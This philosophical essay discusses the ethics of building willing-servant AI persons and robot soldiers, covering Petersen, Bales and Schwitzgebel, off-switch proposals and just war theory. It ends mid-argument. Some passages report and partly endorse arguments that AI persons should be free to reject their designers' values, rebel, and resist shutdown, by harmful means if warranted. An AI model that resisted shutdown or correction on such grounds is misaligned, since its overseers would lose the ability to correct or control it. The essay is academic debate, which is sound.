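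In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) also distinguishes servitude from slavery, which he takes to require forcing people to work against their will. If a laundry robot reasoned about its love of laundry and lost it as a result, forcing it to keep washing would be slavery. He doubts that anyone can own a person, whatever that person is made of. A family could pay to have a robot made, much as they might pay an obstetrician, but they could not stop it from leaving.

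Petersen thinks it wrong to make people who strongly desire to kill or cause pain, who will predictably be miserable, or who crave work that is dangerous for them. B's makers come close to breaking these rules, since soldiers face danger and sometimes kill. However, someone can want to be a soldier without wanting to face danger or kill.

He is not certain that the other buttons are permissible. He sometimes cannot shake the feeling that something is wrong, and he does not know whether it is like the fear people feel when stepping onto a glass bridge they know is safe, or the start of a better objection. He gives the feeling little weight because people's gut reactions to those unlike themselves have often been wrong. Bales replies that instinctive sympathy has also driven many moral reforms.

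### Whether a happy servant can have been wronged

Petersen argues that the laundry robot could not have had a richer life, so its makers do not wrong it by denying it one. The robot did not exist before it had its desires, and if the makers had pressed the sculptor button, somebody else would have come out of the machine. Petersen illustrates this puzzle, which philosophers call the non-identity problem, with the miller's daughter who promises her first child to Rumpelstiltskin. Without the promise she would never have married the king, and that child would never have been born. If the child would rather live with Rumpelstiltskin than not exist, it is hard to say whom the promise harms, though most of us think she should not have made it.

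One solution is that an act can be wrong because it produces less well-being than an alternative, even if it harms nobody in particular. On that view, making the launderer instead of the sculptor may be wrong, but it does not follow that making both is wrong. Petersen argues that if we should never add a good life when better lives are possible, we should try to prevent animals from breeding, and only people who can expect to have the most fortunate children should become parents.

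Petersen acknowledges that this reply leads to a problem. If we accept that adding worthwhile lives never makes the world worse, it is hard to avoid what Derek Parfit called the repugnant conclusion: for any large and very happy population, some much larger one would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Neither Parfit nor Petersen found a solution to this problem.

Bales rejects the assumption that an act can be wrong only if it leaves somebody worse off. A husband who changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier without asking her can wrong her even if she is no worse off. Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. The child might prefer this life to no life, but the couple still act wrongly. Bales explains this with Doran Smolkin's idea that we wrong people by creating them without one of the central goods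 that a flourishing life needs. On this account, autonomy is one of those goods.

*Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)* (Schwitzgebel, 2025) gives a harsher example. Two parents have a child, planning to give it a happy life until age nine and then kill it painlessly so they can spend their money on other things.

These cases show that "it would not otherwise exist" is not a complete defence. They do not yet show that the laundry robot has been wronged, because it has everything it wants, whereas the slave would presumably hate being a slave and the nine-year-old loses years that it would have enjoyed. Anyone who thinks the robot has been wronged therefore needs to name something important that it lacks and does not miss.

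### Slavery, manipulation and unequal relations

Mark Walker imagines a robot nanny, the Mary Poppins 3000, whose makers design it to be satisfied only when it is looking after your children. As soon as someone switches it on, it hurries to your house and begs to be let in. Walker calls it a happy slave. In a passage Petersen quotes, he says its makers have robbed it of "the ability to decide and execute a life plan of its own choosing".

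The nanny carries out a plan, and the dispute is about whether it chose that plan. Petersen would say that it can reconsider, as any person can. But its makers have every reason to ensure that it never does, and an ability they have made sure it won't use is of little value to the nanny.

According to Schwitzgebel's summary, Maciej Musiał objects that designing people to serve creates an unequal relationship, which impairs the servants' freedom and prevents them from forming an independent identity. The designer settles what the servant will care about, and the servant has no comparable influence on the designer. This objection may be too broad, because parents also have far more influence on a small child than the child has on them. But parents normally cannot decide how the relationship will turn out.

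Chomanski (2023), in *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?*, surveys the main objections, including his own earlier one about the makers' character. He argued that anyone who builds a willing servant displays manipulativeness, which he compares to the vices Aristotle described. This objection avoids the non-identity problem because someone can act viciously without making anybody worse off.

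Chomanski nevertheless thinks that building such servants should generally be legal. In one of his examples, a student arrives at university with no idea what she wants to do. A professor who would like an intellectual heir gradually teaches her to love philosophy, then talks her into graduate school without mentioning other careers that would suit her. The professor has behaved badly, but jailing him would be absurd. A professor who slipped her a mind-control pill would be different, because he would override values and abilities she already had. A new robot has none to override, so Chomanski considers the first professor the better comparison. He allows that the law might have to prohibit building extremely servile robots.

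The comparison is too favorable to the makers. The student will meet other professors, read books her own professor dislikes and perhaps come to resent him. A willing servant has no wishes of its own that could lead it away from its makers' influence in a similar way.

### Bales on autonomy

Bales offers the most developed account of what the servant lacks. To avoid easy objections, he imagines servants who are as intelligent as humans, enjoy their work, can leave whenever they like, and never have to do anything immoral. They came into existence wanting to serve, so nobody brainwashed them, and they have no desires unrelated to serving.

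He assumes that autonomy is relational, meaning it depends partly on how other people treat someone, and history-sensitive, as Mele's case of Ann and Beth suggests. Both assumptions are controversial. He argues from them that willing servitude impairs autonomy in two ways.

One argument that a robot servant would lack autonomy is that all its desires derive from someone else's. It wants to vacuum because somebody wants a clean floor, and to cook because somebody wants dinner. If that person stopped caring about floors, it would stop wanting to vacuum. Bales compares the servant to the philosopher Thomas Hill's example of a wife who wears the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants to see. She seems not to govern her own life, even though she has some other desires, which the servant does not. On this view, the servant does not respond properly to its own worth, so it lacks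 the self-respect that is part of autonomy.

The other is about why the robot wants these things. Physics, genes and parents shape all of us, but Bales thinks an outside influence undermines autonomy when it shows disrespect for the person as an agent. Makers do this when they shape someone's whole will to suit their own convenience. He adds that Mele's account leads to the same result, since a servant with no contrary desires has nothing that could move it to stop serving.

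Part of Bales's objection does not apply to Petersen's laundry robot. The robot loves laundry for its own sake and might go on washing after its owner had lost interest, so its desires are not derivative. But its makers still chose those desires to suit themselves, and Bales objects to that as well.

Musiał thinks that selecting a being's desires before it exists is enough to impair its autonomy. Bales doubts this, just as he doubts that he would be less autonomous if a god had designed him. He suspects that makers can leave a creature's autonomy intact if they choose its goals with its flourishing in mind and leave it plenty of freedom to decide how to flourish. A's makers could meet this condition, even though they decided how curious and patient it would be, but B's makers chose its goal because they wanted a recruit.

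It may seem strange that the makers' motives should matter, since two robots could have the same psychology even if one was given it for its own good and the other so that it would do laundry. Bales can answer that autonomy is partly a matter of standing, because a slave whose master never gives an order is still a slave. But if so, someone could lose some autonomy without losing any ability to understand or control what they do, and blame depends on those abilities.

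### The Cow, the butler and two design policies

Schwitzgebel and Garza take their best-known case from a comic novel by Douglas Adams. In a restaurant, a cow introduces itself to Arthur as the dish of the day and recommends its rump. The cow's whole aim in life is to be eaten, so it is offended when Arthur, horrified, orders a salad. His friends point out that he has often eaten cows that did not consent.

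The Cow is as intelligent as the diners, and its life matters as much as theirs, but it values its life less than a good steak. Schwitzgebel and Garza conclude that its makers have denied it self-respect. Under their Self-Respect Design Policy, an AI that deserves the same moral consideration as a human should have a proper appreciation of its own worth.

Robo-Jeeves, named after the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's stories, is made to want whatever his owner, Bertie Wooster, wants. He brings tea and scones, deals with unwelcome visitors and salts the food exactly as Wooster likes it. He would also burn off his own legs to make Wooster smile, and he agrees with all of Wooster's political opinions. If Wooster prefers tea to coffee, coffee to cocoa and cocoa to tea, Jeeves must adopt the same circular preferences. If Wooster dies, Jeeves has to find something else to want, whereas Wooster would grieve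 for Jeeves but keep most of his own desires.

Schwitzgebel and Garza also propose a Value-Openness Design Policy, under which any AI with a human-like ability to reflect on its values should get enough time and experience to explore other values and perhaps adopt them. They call giving someone the ability without the opportunity a "teasing half-gift". This is why they prefer Second Probe's upbringing to Sun Probe's. B's makers would have violated the policy by sending B to enlist so hurriedly.

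A robot's makers can follow the first policy and still violate the second. A laundry robot might have enough self-respect to insist on its days off, refuse to work with bleach and decline to run into a burning house for a shirt. But if it had gone directly from the factory to the laundry room, its makers would have violated the second policy. Petersen thinks that making the Cow would probably be impermissible, so the disagreement is about more dignified servants like this robot.

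### Schwitzgebel's argument against safe and aligned persons

Schwitzgebel extends the Self-Respect policy to a much larger target. He calls an AI system safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match human goals. A great deal of research aims to make AI systems safe and aligned. His argument is short:

1. A safe and aligned AI system cannot reject its designers' values or rebel against oppression.
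2. Any AI system with humanlike moral standing should be able to do both.
3. So no AI system with humanlike moral standing should be safe and aligned.

Schwitzgebel's example of what is wrong with such a person is Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. She is an Artificial Friend who would gladly die to make a girl called Josie slightly better off, and she ends her days in a junkyard, contentedly remembering her years of service. Because someone might object that Klara could rebel but never would, Schwitzgebel offers a version of the argument with a weaker first premise and a correspondingly stronger second one. The first premise is that safe and aligned systems have no tendency to reconsider their designers' values and no inclination to rebel if people oppress them. The second is that an AI with humanlike moral standing should have both the tendency and the inclination.

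The second premise depends on the value of self-respect, which Schwitzgebel defends partly by analogy. If you saw a train's passengers in a mirror, thought that each of them deserved respect, and then recognised one of them as yourself, it would be bizarre to make an exception for yourself. Schwitzgebel concedes that a classical utilitarian, who cares only about pleasure and suffering, might welcome a world full of delighted slaves.

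Self-respect is compatible with humble work. Schwitzgebel describes Cam, who graduated from his university in the 1980s and has cleaned its student cafeteria ever since. Cam likes the job, stops professors for brief intellectual conversations, reads in the evenings and rides his motorcycle through the desert at weekends. A robot could live like this, but it would leave if the job became intolerable, and it would not give up its motorcycle just because a human wanted it. It would therefore be neither safe nor aligned.

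The argument works well against obedience, but it is weaker against milder forms of safety. Schwitzgebel thinks that self-respecting persons should be ready to rebel, violently if people treat them badly enough. Yet a pacifist can refuse to kill anybody, even to save her own life, without thinking that she matters less than her attacker. A robot with the same convictions could go on strike, sue its employer and keep its own property. It would not be safe by his definition, but most people would be glad to have it as a neighbor. However, its makers could not guarantee that it would remain a pacifist without preventing it from reconsidering.

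Schwitzgebel allows exceptions to the policy in emergencies, such as if creating one safe and aligned superintelligent person were the only way to save humanity. He does not say which lesser dangers would justify an exception. This leaves a large gap, because many people who want safe AI already believe humanity is in danger.

### Blaming a willing servant

Suppose the robot nanny has taken Jack and Jill to the beach, and a stranger's child is drowning a few metres away. Jack and Jill are safe, but they are eating ice creams and would be upset if their nanny left them. The robot stays with them, and the child drowns.

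The makers may have wronged the robot, but that alone does not excuse what it does. A man whose parents manipulated him into joining the family law firm has a complaint against them, but he is still to blame if he robs his clients. The same test applies to the nanny as to the robot that could not give up its map. The nanny deserves blame if it could have treated the drowning child as a reason to get up, but not if its makers gave Jack and Jill's happiness so much weight that nothing else could have moved it. In that case the makers would be responsible for the death, as well as for what they did to the nanny.

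Robo-Jeeves has a more unusual excuse, which is that his moral judgments follow Wooster's. If Wooster comes to believe that the neighbours do not matter, Jeeves will find this wise and may help to burgle them. He therefore fails Semler's test of control by moral reasons, because he would have decided differently only if Wooster had. He may know exactly what burglary does to people, but this knowledge affects his conduct only if Wooster gives it weight. His makers have created a person whom others can wrong but cannot properly hold responsible for what he does on Wooster's behalf.

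Schwitzgebel and Garza hold that the Cow's creators, not the Cow, are to blame for its lack of self-respect. That is reasonable, since the Cow fails only itself and cannot see that it does. But the Cow could be to blame for harming someone else, for example if it pushed a waiter down the stairs in its hurry to reach the kitchen, provided it understood that the fall could hurt the waiter.

A robot servant that can refuse a wicked order has some standard of its own, so it is not entirely subservient. If it cannot refuse, the order is still wicked, and both the people who gave it and the makers who wanted complete obedience are to blame.

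Unlike Jeeves, B wants to be a soldier, not to please anyone. It also has its own view of what soldiers may do, so it cannot pass the blame to its makers in this way.

### Persons whose goals nobody can predict

If these criticisms of willing servants are right, anyone who builds a person should make it more like A. But A shot its prisoners, and a robot that can give up a goal can also adopt a terrible one. Schwitzgebel and Garza admit that persons whose final values we cannot predict might be less useful to us and more dangerous to human existence, and they conclude that it might be wise never to create them.

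Bales's concession suggests a compromise. Makers could give a robot a strong aversion to cruelty, for its own good as well as ours, and let it choose its other goals, much as parents try to do with their children. This aversion would probably reduce the danger but could not remove it, because a person who keeps reconsidering its makers' values may eventually reconsider the aversion too.

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) would avoid the problem by building no such persons. She thinks robots should be servants we own, and that it would be wrong to build robots to which we owe what we owe persons. Despite the title, she does not want anyone to own people. She says builders should back up each robot's memories elsewhere and make its body easy to replace, so that nobody has to hesitate between saving a robot and saving a human from a fire. Her later paper, *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*,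 concludes that we have an obligation not to build AI to which we would have obligations.

Schwitzgebel has no objection to safe and aligned AI that is not a person. But we may not know which systems are persons, so Schwitzgebel and Garza propose a Design Policy of the Excluded Middle, which says we should avoid creating AIs if it is unclear whether they deserve moral consideration similar to that of humans. Treating such AIs as persons could lead us to let five people die in a fire to save six robots that feel nothing, while treating them as things could mean keeping slaves. In *Humanlike*, a book under contract with Princeton University Press, Schwitzgebel predicts that AIs with this uncertain status will exist within five to thirty years.

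Schwitzgebel advises against designing AI to be safe and aligned unless we know that it lacks humanlike moral standing. AI companies do not follow this advice. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a constitution for them in January 2026. Under the constitution, Claude should generally put safety first when its aims conflict, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development. Anthropic gives safety this priority because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values without knowing it. The company says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status.

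This arrangement makes sense if the models are not persons, and Howells-Whitaker and Lazar's doubts about present systems support that view. If they are persons, it resembles the authority of parents over a child whose judgment they cannot yet trust. Such authority can be legitimate, but its legitimacy depends partly on its ending when the child grows up.

Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, thinks that even concern for AI models' welfare is dangerous. He argues that if developers tell models during training that their welfare matters, the models will become very hard to control. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) also names him among several prominent figures who fear that giving AI systems rights would make it harder to require an off-switch.

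Alexander and Simon reply that the law could provide both. Their proposal, which they base mainly on American law, depends on the difference between killing a machine and pausing it. If someone switches off an AI person but stores its state and the numerical weights that determine how it behaves, it can later resume where it stopped. It loses some liberty, as a human in quarantine does, but not its life. They do not recommend building such persons, and intend the proposal for a world in which somebody has built them anyway.

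Under Alexander and Simon's scheme, a monitoring system that is not a person would suspend an AI person that showed signs of becoming dangerous. A board of humans and AI persons would then review the case. Because the suspended person would be unconscious, an agent it had chosen in advance could speak for it. The government would have to justify the suspension at regular reviews, since an endless pause is equivalent to deletion. They argue that a legal guarantee of this kind would give capable systems less reason to resist. *Prudential rights for strategically capable AI* (2026) similarly argues for quasi-rights as a way to reduce the risk of conflict with systems that can threaten or bargain.

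Temporary suspension with a right of appeal would suit A better than servitude. A could still choose its own life, and a self-respecting person can accept a fair hearing, as human beings do. Schwitzgebel thinks that AI persons should be inclined to resist attempts to shut them down, by harmful means if the situation warrants it, but such a suspension seldom would.

But an off-switch helps only if someone uses it in time. A had served for months without harming a prisoner, and it needed only seconds to fire. To prevent the shooting, the monitor would have had to suspend A for something it had not yet done. Alexander and Simon say this use of prediction may be the most controversial part of their proposal, though they point to existing laws that allow confinement based on future risk.

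The board would also have to decide what to do with A while it was switched off. Alexander and Simon suggest that treatment might consist of retraining, and say that courts should examine any such treatment with the greatest care. They hope to distinguish education from brainwashing. If the board simply rewrote A's values so that A no longer wanted to be a soldier, it would be doing what the dean did to Beth.

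## Enlisting in an armed service

An army has no right to keep a man who enlisted while drunk or at gunpoint. For an enlistment to be valid, the recruit should know what the job involves, be mature enough to judge it, have other ways to make a living, be under no threat, and have some way to leave. If A or B enlisted without one of these conditions being met, the army may wrong that robot just by holding it to its enlistment.

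### Whether the signatures count

A learned about armies from colleagues, newspapers and perhaps a former soldier at the school where it taught. B may have known more facts about military life in its first week than A did after years, but its makers, who wanted a recruit, chose all of those facts. The facts could still be accurate. As a check, a careful army would have someone with nothing to gain tell B about the injuries, the boredom and the wars that go badly.

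Nobody threatened either robot. In *Why Autonomous Agents Should Not Be Built for War*, Zárdai (2023) treats an act as voluntary when the agent is free from duress and coercion and knows what it is doing. A built-in wish that B can drop is not a threat, so B enlisted voluntarily in this sense if its makers told it the truth.

A had two other careers to go back to, while B could do other work but hadn't been offered any. Many human recruits come from towns with few jobs, and we don't usually call their enlistment invalid, though we may think badly of a country that leaves them so little choice. Robots could have even less choice. If the army were the only supplier of the spare parts A needed, A would have to enlist to stay alive, however many careers it had tried.

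Armies make leaving difficult because they cannot let people resign in the middle of a battle. Still, the British Army lets new recruits leave by right during an early period, and fixed terms of service eventually release the others. Robots need fixed terms even more than humans do, because a contract that runs until the soldier is no longer fit to serve might last thirty years for a human but could bind a robot with replaceable parts for ever.

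### Old enough to enlist

A United Nations protocol of 2000 forbids states to conscript anyone under 18. They may accept volunteers from 16, but only if the volunteer's parents consent, the volunteer understands the duties of the job, and there is reliable proof of age. Britain takes recruits at 16 and the United States at 17. B could prove its age, but at a week old it would be below the minimum. Its makers' consent would not protect it, because they built it to enlist. Under the statute of the International Criminal Court, enlisting children under 15 is a war crime, but its drafters had no reason to consider whether a newly built adult is a child.

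The law uses age as a rough guide to judgment because testing every applicant would be impractical. Most 18-year-olds can foresee consequences, resist pressure and imagine wanting something different in ten years' time, unlike most 12-year-olds, who cannot do so reliably. B could pass a test of these abilities in its first week, because its makers gave it A's judgment. Zárdai would probably accept this, at least where responsibility is concerned. He answers the objection that machines have no childhood by saying that a responsible agent needs to reason and decide as humans do, but does not need a human past.

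But people also gain experience over the years that helps them judge. B could reason well about a ten-year commitment without ever having kept a commitment for a month. It had probably never lost a friend or regretted a decision. A sensible rule for beings that start as adults might require a test of judgment and a period of independent life, perhaps a year or two, before any army could accept them. This rule would apply Schwitzgebel and Garza's policy on exploring values to military recruitment.

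The law already requires more maturity for making a binding commitment than for being held responsible for a crime. In England a child can be guilty of a crime at ten but cannot join the army until sixteen. B may likewise have been too inexperienced to sign away years of its life, yet experienced enough to know that it must not shoot prisoners. By the time of the shooting it had also spent months among soldiers who had done other things. If it could have left without penalty and decided to stay, that decision would partly supply the consent that its signature lacked.

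### Sparrow's paradox

Armies have a further reason to ask whether they want recruits like these. Sparrow notes that part of the appeal of military robots is that a government can send them into battle without risking its own soldiers. He argues that this advantage would disappear if the robots could answer for what they did:

1. Armies want robots to fight so that fewer of their soldiers die.
2. It is wrong to use a weapon that chooses its own targets unless somebody can answer for the deaths it causes.
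3. A robot could answer for them itself only if its suffering made the same moral demands on us as a human being's.
4. A robot like that would be a full moral person, and its death would matter as much as a human soldier's.
5. So an army that sent such robots to war would still be risking its soldiers' lives.

Sparrow does not think machines will ever meet the condition in the third step. A and B meet it if they can suffer. Whether or not they can, they matter as much as human soldiers because they are persons.

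The paradox removes one motive for building robot soldiers, but Sparrow mentions others. Armies expect uncrewed aircraft to be much cheaper than the ones they replace, and he predicts that air combat will often require decisions faster than a human can make them. Robot persons might be quick enough to survive where human pilots would not. If two robot pilots died in a battle that would have killed ten human pilots, there would be eight fewer deaths, even though each robot's life mattered as much as a human's.

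A's own wish to serve does not make its death matter less. We mourn volunteers as much as conscripts. The wish does affect whether the army may expose A to danger, because people may take risks for a cause that others may not impose on them. The paradox has little bearing on A's makers, because they left its future open and had no military purpose to defeat. B's makers wanted a soldier and got one, but they failed if they hoped for one whose loss nobody would need to regret.

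They might then be tempted to try again, with a robot that does not mind dying.

### The Disposable Comrade

Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine an army whose platoons mix human and AI soldiers, because each kind has virtues that the other lacks. The AI soldiers are conscious, funny and compassionate, and they are not interchangeable. In the evenings they talk with the humans about the people they will go home to when the war is over. But their makers have permanently programmed them to give up their lives to spare any human soldier even a small risk. They go first through the door in hostile territory. If a truck has a 5% chance of killing a human soldier, an AI soldier will throw itself in front of it. The AI soldiers are proud of this and call it honor and duty, and far fewer of them than of the humans survive the war.

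Human armies also honour soldiers who die for their comrades, so it takes some care to say what is wrong here. Schwitzgebel thinks it is probably admirable for a soldier to jump on a grenade to save a child or the rest of the platoon. It would be a mistake for the soldier to die to save a child's left hand, or to avert a 5% risk of death to one comrade. A soldier who dies to avert that risk gives up one life to save, on average, a twentieth of a life. To think this a fair exchange, the soldier would have to value a comrade's life at least twenty times as much as its own. If twenty comrades each faced the 5% risk, one would die on average, and the sacrifice would be much more like jumping on the grenade.

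Schwitzgebel does not claim to know exactly where self-respecting sacrifice ends, and comparing the risks is not enough to decide. A father might die to spare his daughter a 5% risk, and few people would call him servile, but he would not do the same for every stranger. The AI soldier makes this sacrifice for any human in the platoon, while the humans feel no such duty towards it. It also cannot reconsider, although its own friends and plans give it good reason to.

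Like the Cow, the Disposable Comrade could still be to blame for harming someone else. It is harder to know whether to praise it for throwing itself on the grenade. It would have done the same for a far worse reason, so we can learn little from its courage about how much it valued the platoon.

A and B can both refuse a pointless death. If either jumps on a grenade, it does so for the sake of the people nearby and deserves the same medal as anyone else who did so.

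### What remains of A's goals under orders

A had chosen its own goals for years before it enlisted in an armed service, which would choose many of them for it. Arandjelović says in *A case for "killer robots"* that professional soldiers surrender their autonomy over whether to fight a war, and that the institutions they surrender it to have repeatedly behaved badly. He thinks soldiers' lack of knowledge at the time is only a partial defence.

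Some ways of letting others direct us are more innocent. A violinist plays what the conductor picks, at the conductor's tempo, but making music is still her own goal. She keeps her reason for being there and the power to leave. A keeps both if its enlistment was valid. Sparrow adds that orders influence an autonomous machine's actions but do not determine them. A soldier still has to decide, each time, to carry out an order.

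Many armies require soldiers to refuse plainly criminal orders, and since the Nuremberg trials international law has not accepted obedience as a complete defence to war crimes. Nobody ordered A or B to shoot, so neither can use that defence. If a sergeant had ordered them to, each would have had a duty to refuse and the ability to do so.

Zárdai considers the objection that machines would make better soldiers because they follow orders more easily and without distress. But a robot that followed every order would be unfit for the job, because it could not fulfill a soldier's duty to refuse criminal orders.

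A soldier can also come to think that fighting itself is wrong. Many countries excuse conscripts who sincerely object to war. The United States also discharges serving volunteers whose beliefs have changed, provided they now object to all wars, not only the current one. Officials who judge such claims usually look for evidence of sincerity in the applicant's past. A could call its former colleagues and pupils as witnesses, but B could call only other soldiers, and the army would have a specification in which B's makers had written that B wanted to be a soldier. The army might decide that B had developed a fault and send for a technician. It would then be treating B's first real departure from its makers' plan as evidence that B had not made up its own mind.

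Ryan Tonkens argued in a 2013 article that autonomous robots should be pacifists. His argument is about what makers ought to put into a robot. He thinks that human beings ought to be pacifists, and that we violate this duty if we build machines willing to kill people in war. Wars might become somewhat less cruel if robots fought them, but he thinks this does not make up for the harm that wars do.

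Anyone who thinks that some wars are just will reject the first step, but a more cautious argument might persuade them. Makers who are unsure whether killing in war is ever right could start a robot off with pacifist convictions and let it reconsider them, as many Quaker parents do with their children. That robot would need to find reasons to enlist, whereas B, whose makers did the opposite, would have had to find reasons to stay out.

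A's makers built it without a career in mind, so Tonkens's question is different for A. If pacifism is correct, A was wrong to enlist, but so was every human in its regiment.

### Answering for an unjust war

Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) shaped the modern debate, thought that joining an unjust war is not a wrong for which a soldier deserves blame. Lazar (2017), in *Evaluating the Revisionist Critique of Just War Theory*, summarises him as holding that soldiers fight permissibly, whatever their side is fighting for, if they attack only combatants and keep unintended harm to others in proportion to the military aim. Jeff McMahan, the leading critic of this view, explains in a reading for an Open University course that it makes the justice of the war the responsibility of those who have a role in deciding whether to fight it.

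The Open University's *III Consent*, another extract from McMahan, quotes Walzer's reasons. If soldiers fight freely, choosing one another as enemies, their war is not a crime, and the rules of war rest on consent, as in a boxing match. If they fight without freedom, "their war is not their crime," and the rules rest on what Walzer calls a "shared servitude".

Neither description fits A. It chose the army freely, but unlike a boxer who has agreed to a fight, it did not choose its enemies or design its battles. It was not in servitude either, since it could have gone on teaching. Many human volunteers are in the same position. B is closer to servitude, because its makers decided that it would want to be a soldier, but it was not in servitude if it could leave.

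According to the Open University's guide to McMahan's criticism of Walzer, McMahan objects to the comparison with boxing because combatants do not always consent. A farmer who picks up a rifle because an army has invaded her valley accepts the risk of being shot, but she has not agreed that the invaders may shoot her. As for servitude, the Mises Institute's review of McMahan's *Killing in War* reports his reply that conscription and the threat of prison at best excuse soldiers for fighting on the unjust side. They do not make it right to fight, and not all of these soldiers are conscripts. Sometimes a soldier has a duty to disobey even if the penalty is harsh.

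Two further defences of the ordinary soldier are that soldiers act for their country and not as individuals, and that they cannot know whether their country's cause is just. McMahan (2007), in *Collectivist defenses of the moral equality of combatants*, rejects the first. He answers the second by arguing that when soldiers are uncertain, the moral risks favour refusing over obeying. Wrongly fighting may kill people who had done nothing to deserve it, which is worse than leaving a just army one soldier short. The argument is weaker when refusing would leave civilians undefended, since wrongly refusing then leads to deaths too.

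On Walzer's view, neither robot is to blame for enlisting, even if the war turns out to be a war of conquest. On McMahan's view, both may be to blame, and here the difference between them matters. A had years to read about its country's disputes and no pressing need to join up. B had a week, and only what its makers had told it to go on, so it has a good excuse for enlisting when it did. That excuse weakens with time, because after some months B could have worked out what the war was for, and by staying it took part knowingly.

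McMahan finds some encouragement for reluctant soldiers in S. L. A. Marshall's claim that only about 15–20% of American combat infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons. Historians have since questioned Marshall's figures, but if he was even roughly right, many men avoided killing without openly refusing. Robots might find this harder, because an officer who could read A's memory would know whether it had aimed to miss.

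Neither side in this debate would permit shooting the prisoners. Walzer permits soldiers to fight only if they keep the rules, and McMahan does not think a just cause would permit A to shoot people who had surrendered.

The idea that soldiers consent to being attacked also leads to an objection specific to robots. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, suggest that combatants have a sort of contract in which each gives up the right not to be a target, but only to other human beings. A machine that cannot understand the value of a human life is not a party to the contract, so an army that sends one to kill people breaks it. McMahan's doubts about consent apply here too. But if there is such a contract, its reason for excluding machines does not apply to A and B, who do understand that value. The contract might need to change so that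 enemies knew they could face robots, and the robots would have to accept becoming targets.

### Killing for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser make a more general objection, which would apply even if a machine only ever killed the people a good soldier would kill. Put in steps, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A decision to kill somebody in war is morally flawed unless the agent makes it for the right reasons.
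2. To act for a reason, an agent must have attitudes such as beliefs and desires.
3. Something that runs on algorithms cannot have such attitudes.
4. So a machine's decision to kill is always flawed, however good the result.

In support of the first step, they describe a racist who joins a just war because it lets him kill people of a race he hates. He shoots only lawful targets and never uses more force than the rules allow. Most of us would still be troubled by what he does and reluctant to send him. They also compare autonomous weapons with a sociopathic soldier who obeys orders but does not care about right and wrong. In their view, this flaw always counts against using such weapons, but saving enough lives could outweigh it.

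Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, denies that a targeting decision is flawed just because a machine made it. In Arandjelović's account of her replies, Burri finds no explanation of why a machine's lack of reasons should matter if it always decides correctly. She rejects the comparison with a sociopathic soldier, because he behaves well only while his officers give him decent orders. She thinks killing someone for bad reasons, or for none, can show disrespect only if the killer is capable of having reasons, so a weapon that cannot have reasons shows no more disrespect than a falling rock.

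Burri's defence of machines does not extend to A and B. The original objection does not apply to them, since they have beliefs and desires and can respond to moral reasons. But because they can have reasons, it matters which reasons they have. If A shot an armed enemy in a just battle because it despised humans, its decision would be flawed in the same way as the racist's, and it could not excuse itself as only a machine. An autonomous missile would not have this fault, so in one respect a robot person can do worse than the missile.

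Arandjelović quotes Burri as saying that, where the risk to the just side is very small, the best way for an unjust combatant to be killed is by a just combatant who feels the weight of the decision and acts with empathy. A might meet this standard if it has feelings, but a missile could not.

An opponent could defend the third step by saying that A runs on algorithms too, so it has no reasons of its own. Arandjelović answers that a reason is only a representation of knowledge that moves an agent to act, whether it is stored in connections between brain cells or in the numerical weights of an artificial network. This definition is too broad, since a chess program's evaluation of a position would count as a reason. Zac Cogley, in The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, cites a better test from Bertram Malle and Matthias Scheutz, who say that a robot shows choice and intentional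 action if it can acquire information about the world and use it to act in accordance with its goals. Passing this test doesn't show that a robot can act for a moral reason, but by hypothesis A and B can do that too.

Arandjelović also doubts that human soldiers usually kill for the right reasons. He says that few of them understand the moral case for the wars they fight in, and that when they act rightly, it is largely by accident. If he is right, the flaw that Purves, Jenkins and Strawser have found is present in most killing in war, whoever does it. A, which thought about the army for years before joining, may understand its reasons better than the average recruit.

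### Zárdai against building agents for war

Zárdai thinks nobody should build a robot to make its own decisions about killing. A robot that does not resemble a human being cannot understand what is at stake or be held responsible for the deaths. One that does can value things, suffer and be afraid, so creating it only to send it to war would be unacceptably cruel.

Zárdai illustrates the understanding that soldiers need with an example from Afghanistan. An American patrol was approaching a house that had sheltered Taliban fighters. The people inside sent out a young child to look after the animals and see where the soldiers were. The soldiers expected an ambush and, on his reading of the rules of war, could have treated the child as a combatant. They held their fire and dispersed. Zárdai thinks compassion probably played a part, perhaps because some of them remembered their own children.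 A machine that only matched the child's behaviour against a list of hostile acts might have fired.

Zárdai also argues that human-like robots would be disappointing soldiers. Like humans, they could be bored, frightened or tempted to run away, and their abilities would stay within the human range unless engineers gave them a different way of processing information. In that case, we might no longer understand them well enough to hold them responsible. He supports this by citing work on brain implants that improved people's memory by following the patterns of their own brain cells. But the implants raised recall test scores by 37%. A soldier who remembered maps and faces that much better would have a real advantage, and nobody would say she was no longer responsible for her actions.

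Armies would also have to choose which humans to copy. Zárdai asks whether we would want more of the people who do well in war. The most efficient bomber pilots might also kill the most civilians, and an effective sergeant might do lasting damage to recruits.

The argument from cruelty is stronger than the argument from performance. Human soldiers may be supporting a family or saving to start a business, and most eventually leave the army. Zárdai fears that a robot built only for war, by contrast, would have nothing else to live for. That would be true of many possible robots, but B shares A's interests and convictions and could take up teaching when its term ended.

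Zárdai sets aside robots that would serve in the military for a period as part of a full life, which he calls a separate topic. A is such a robot, so his argument gives no reason to refuse to enlist it. If B tried to enlist, the recruiting officer would do better to ask it to come back in a year.

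## Who answers when a robot soldier commits a war crime

An army that enlists robots like A and B will need to know whom to put on trial if one of them shoots prisoners. Sparrow asked this about a pilotless aircraft that chooses its own targets. He concluded that there may be nobody to try, which would leave a responsibility gap.

In his example, an artificial intelligence directs the aircraft and deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. It has not mistaken them for anyone else or misunderstood its orders. Perhaps it has calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it wants to frighten the enemy soldiers who are watching, or to avenge other robots lost in battle. A human pilot who did this would face a charge of war crimes. Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

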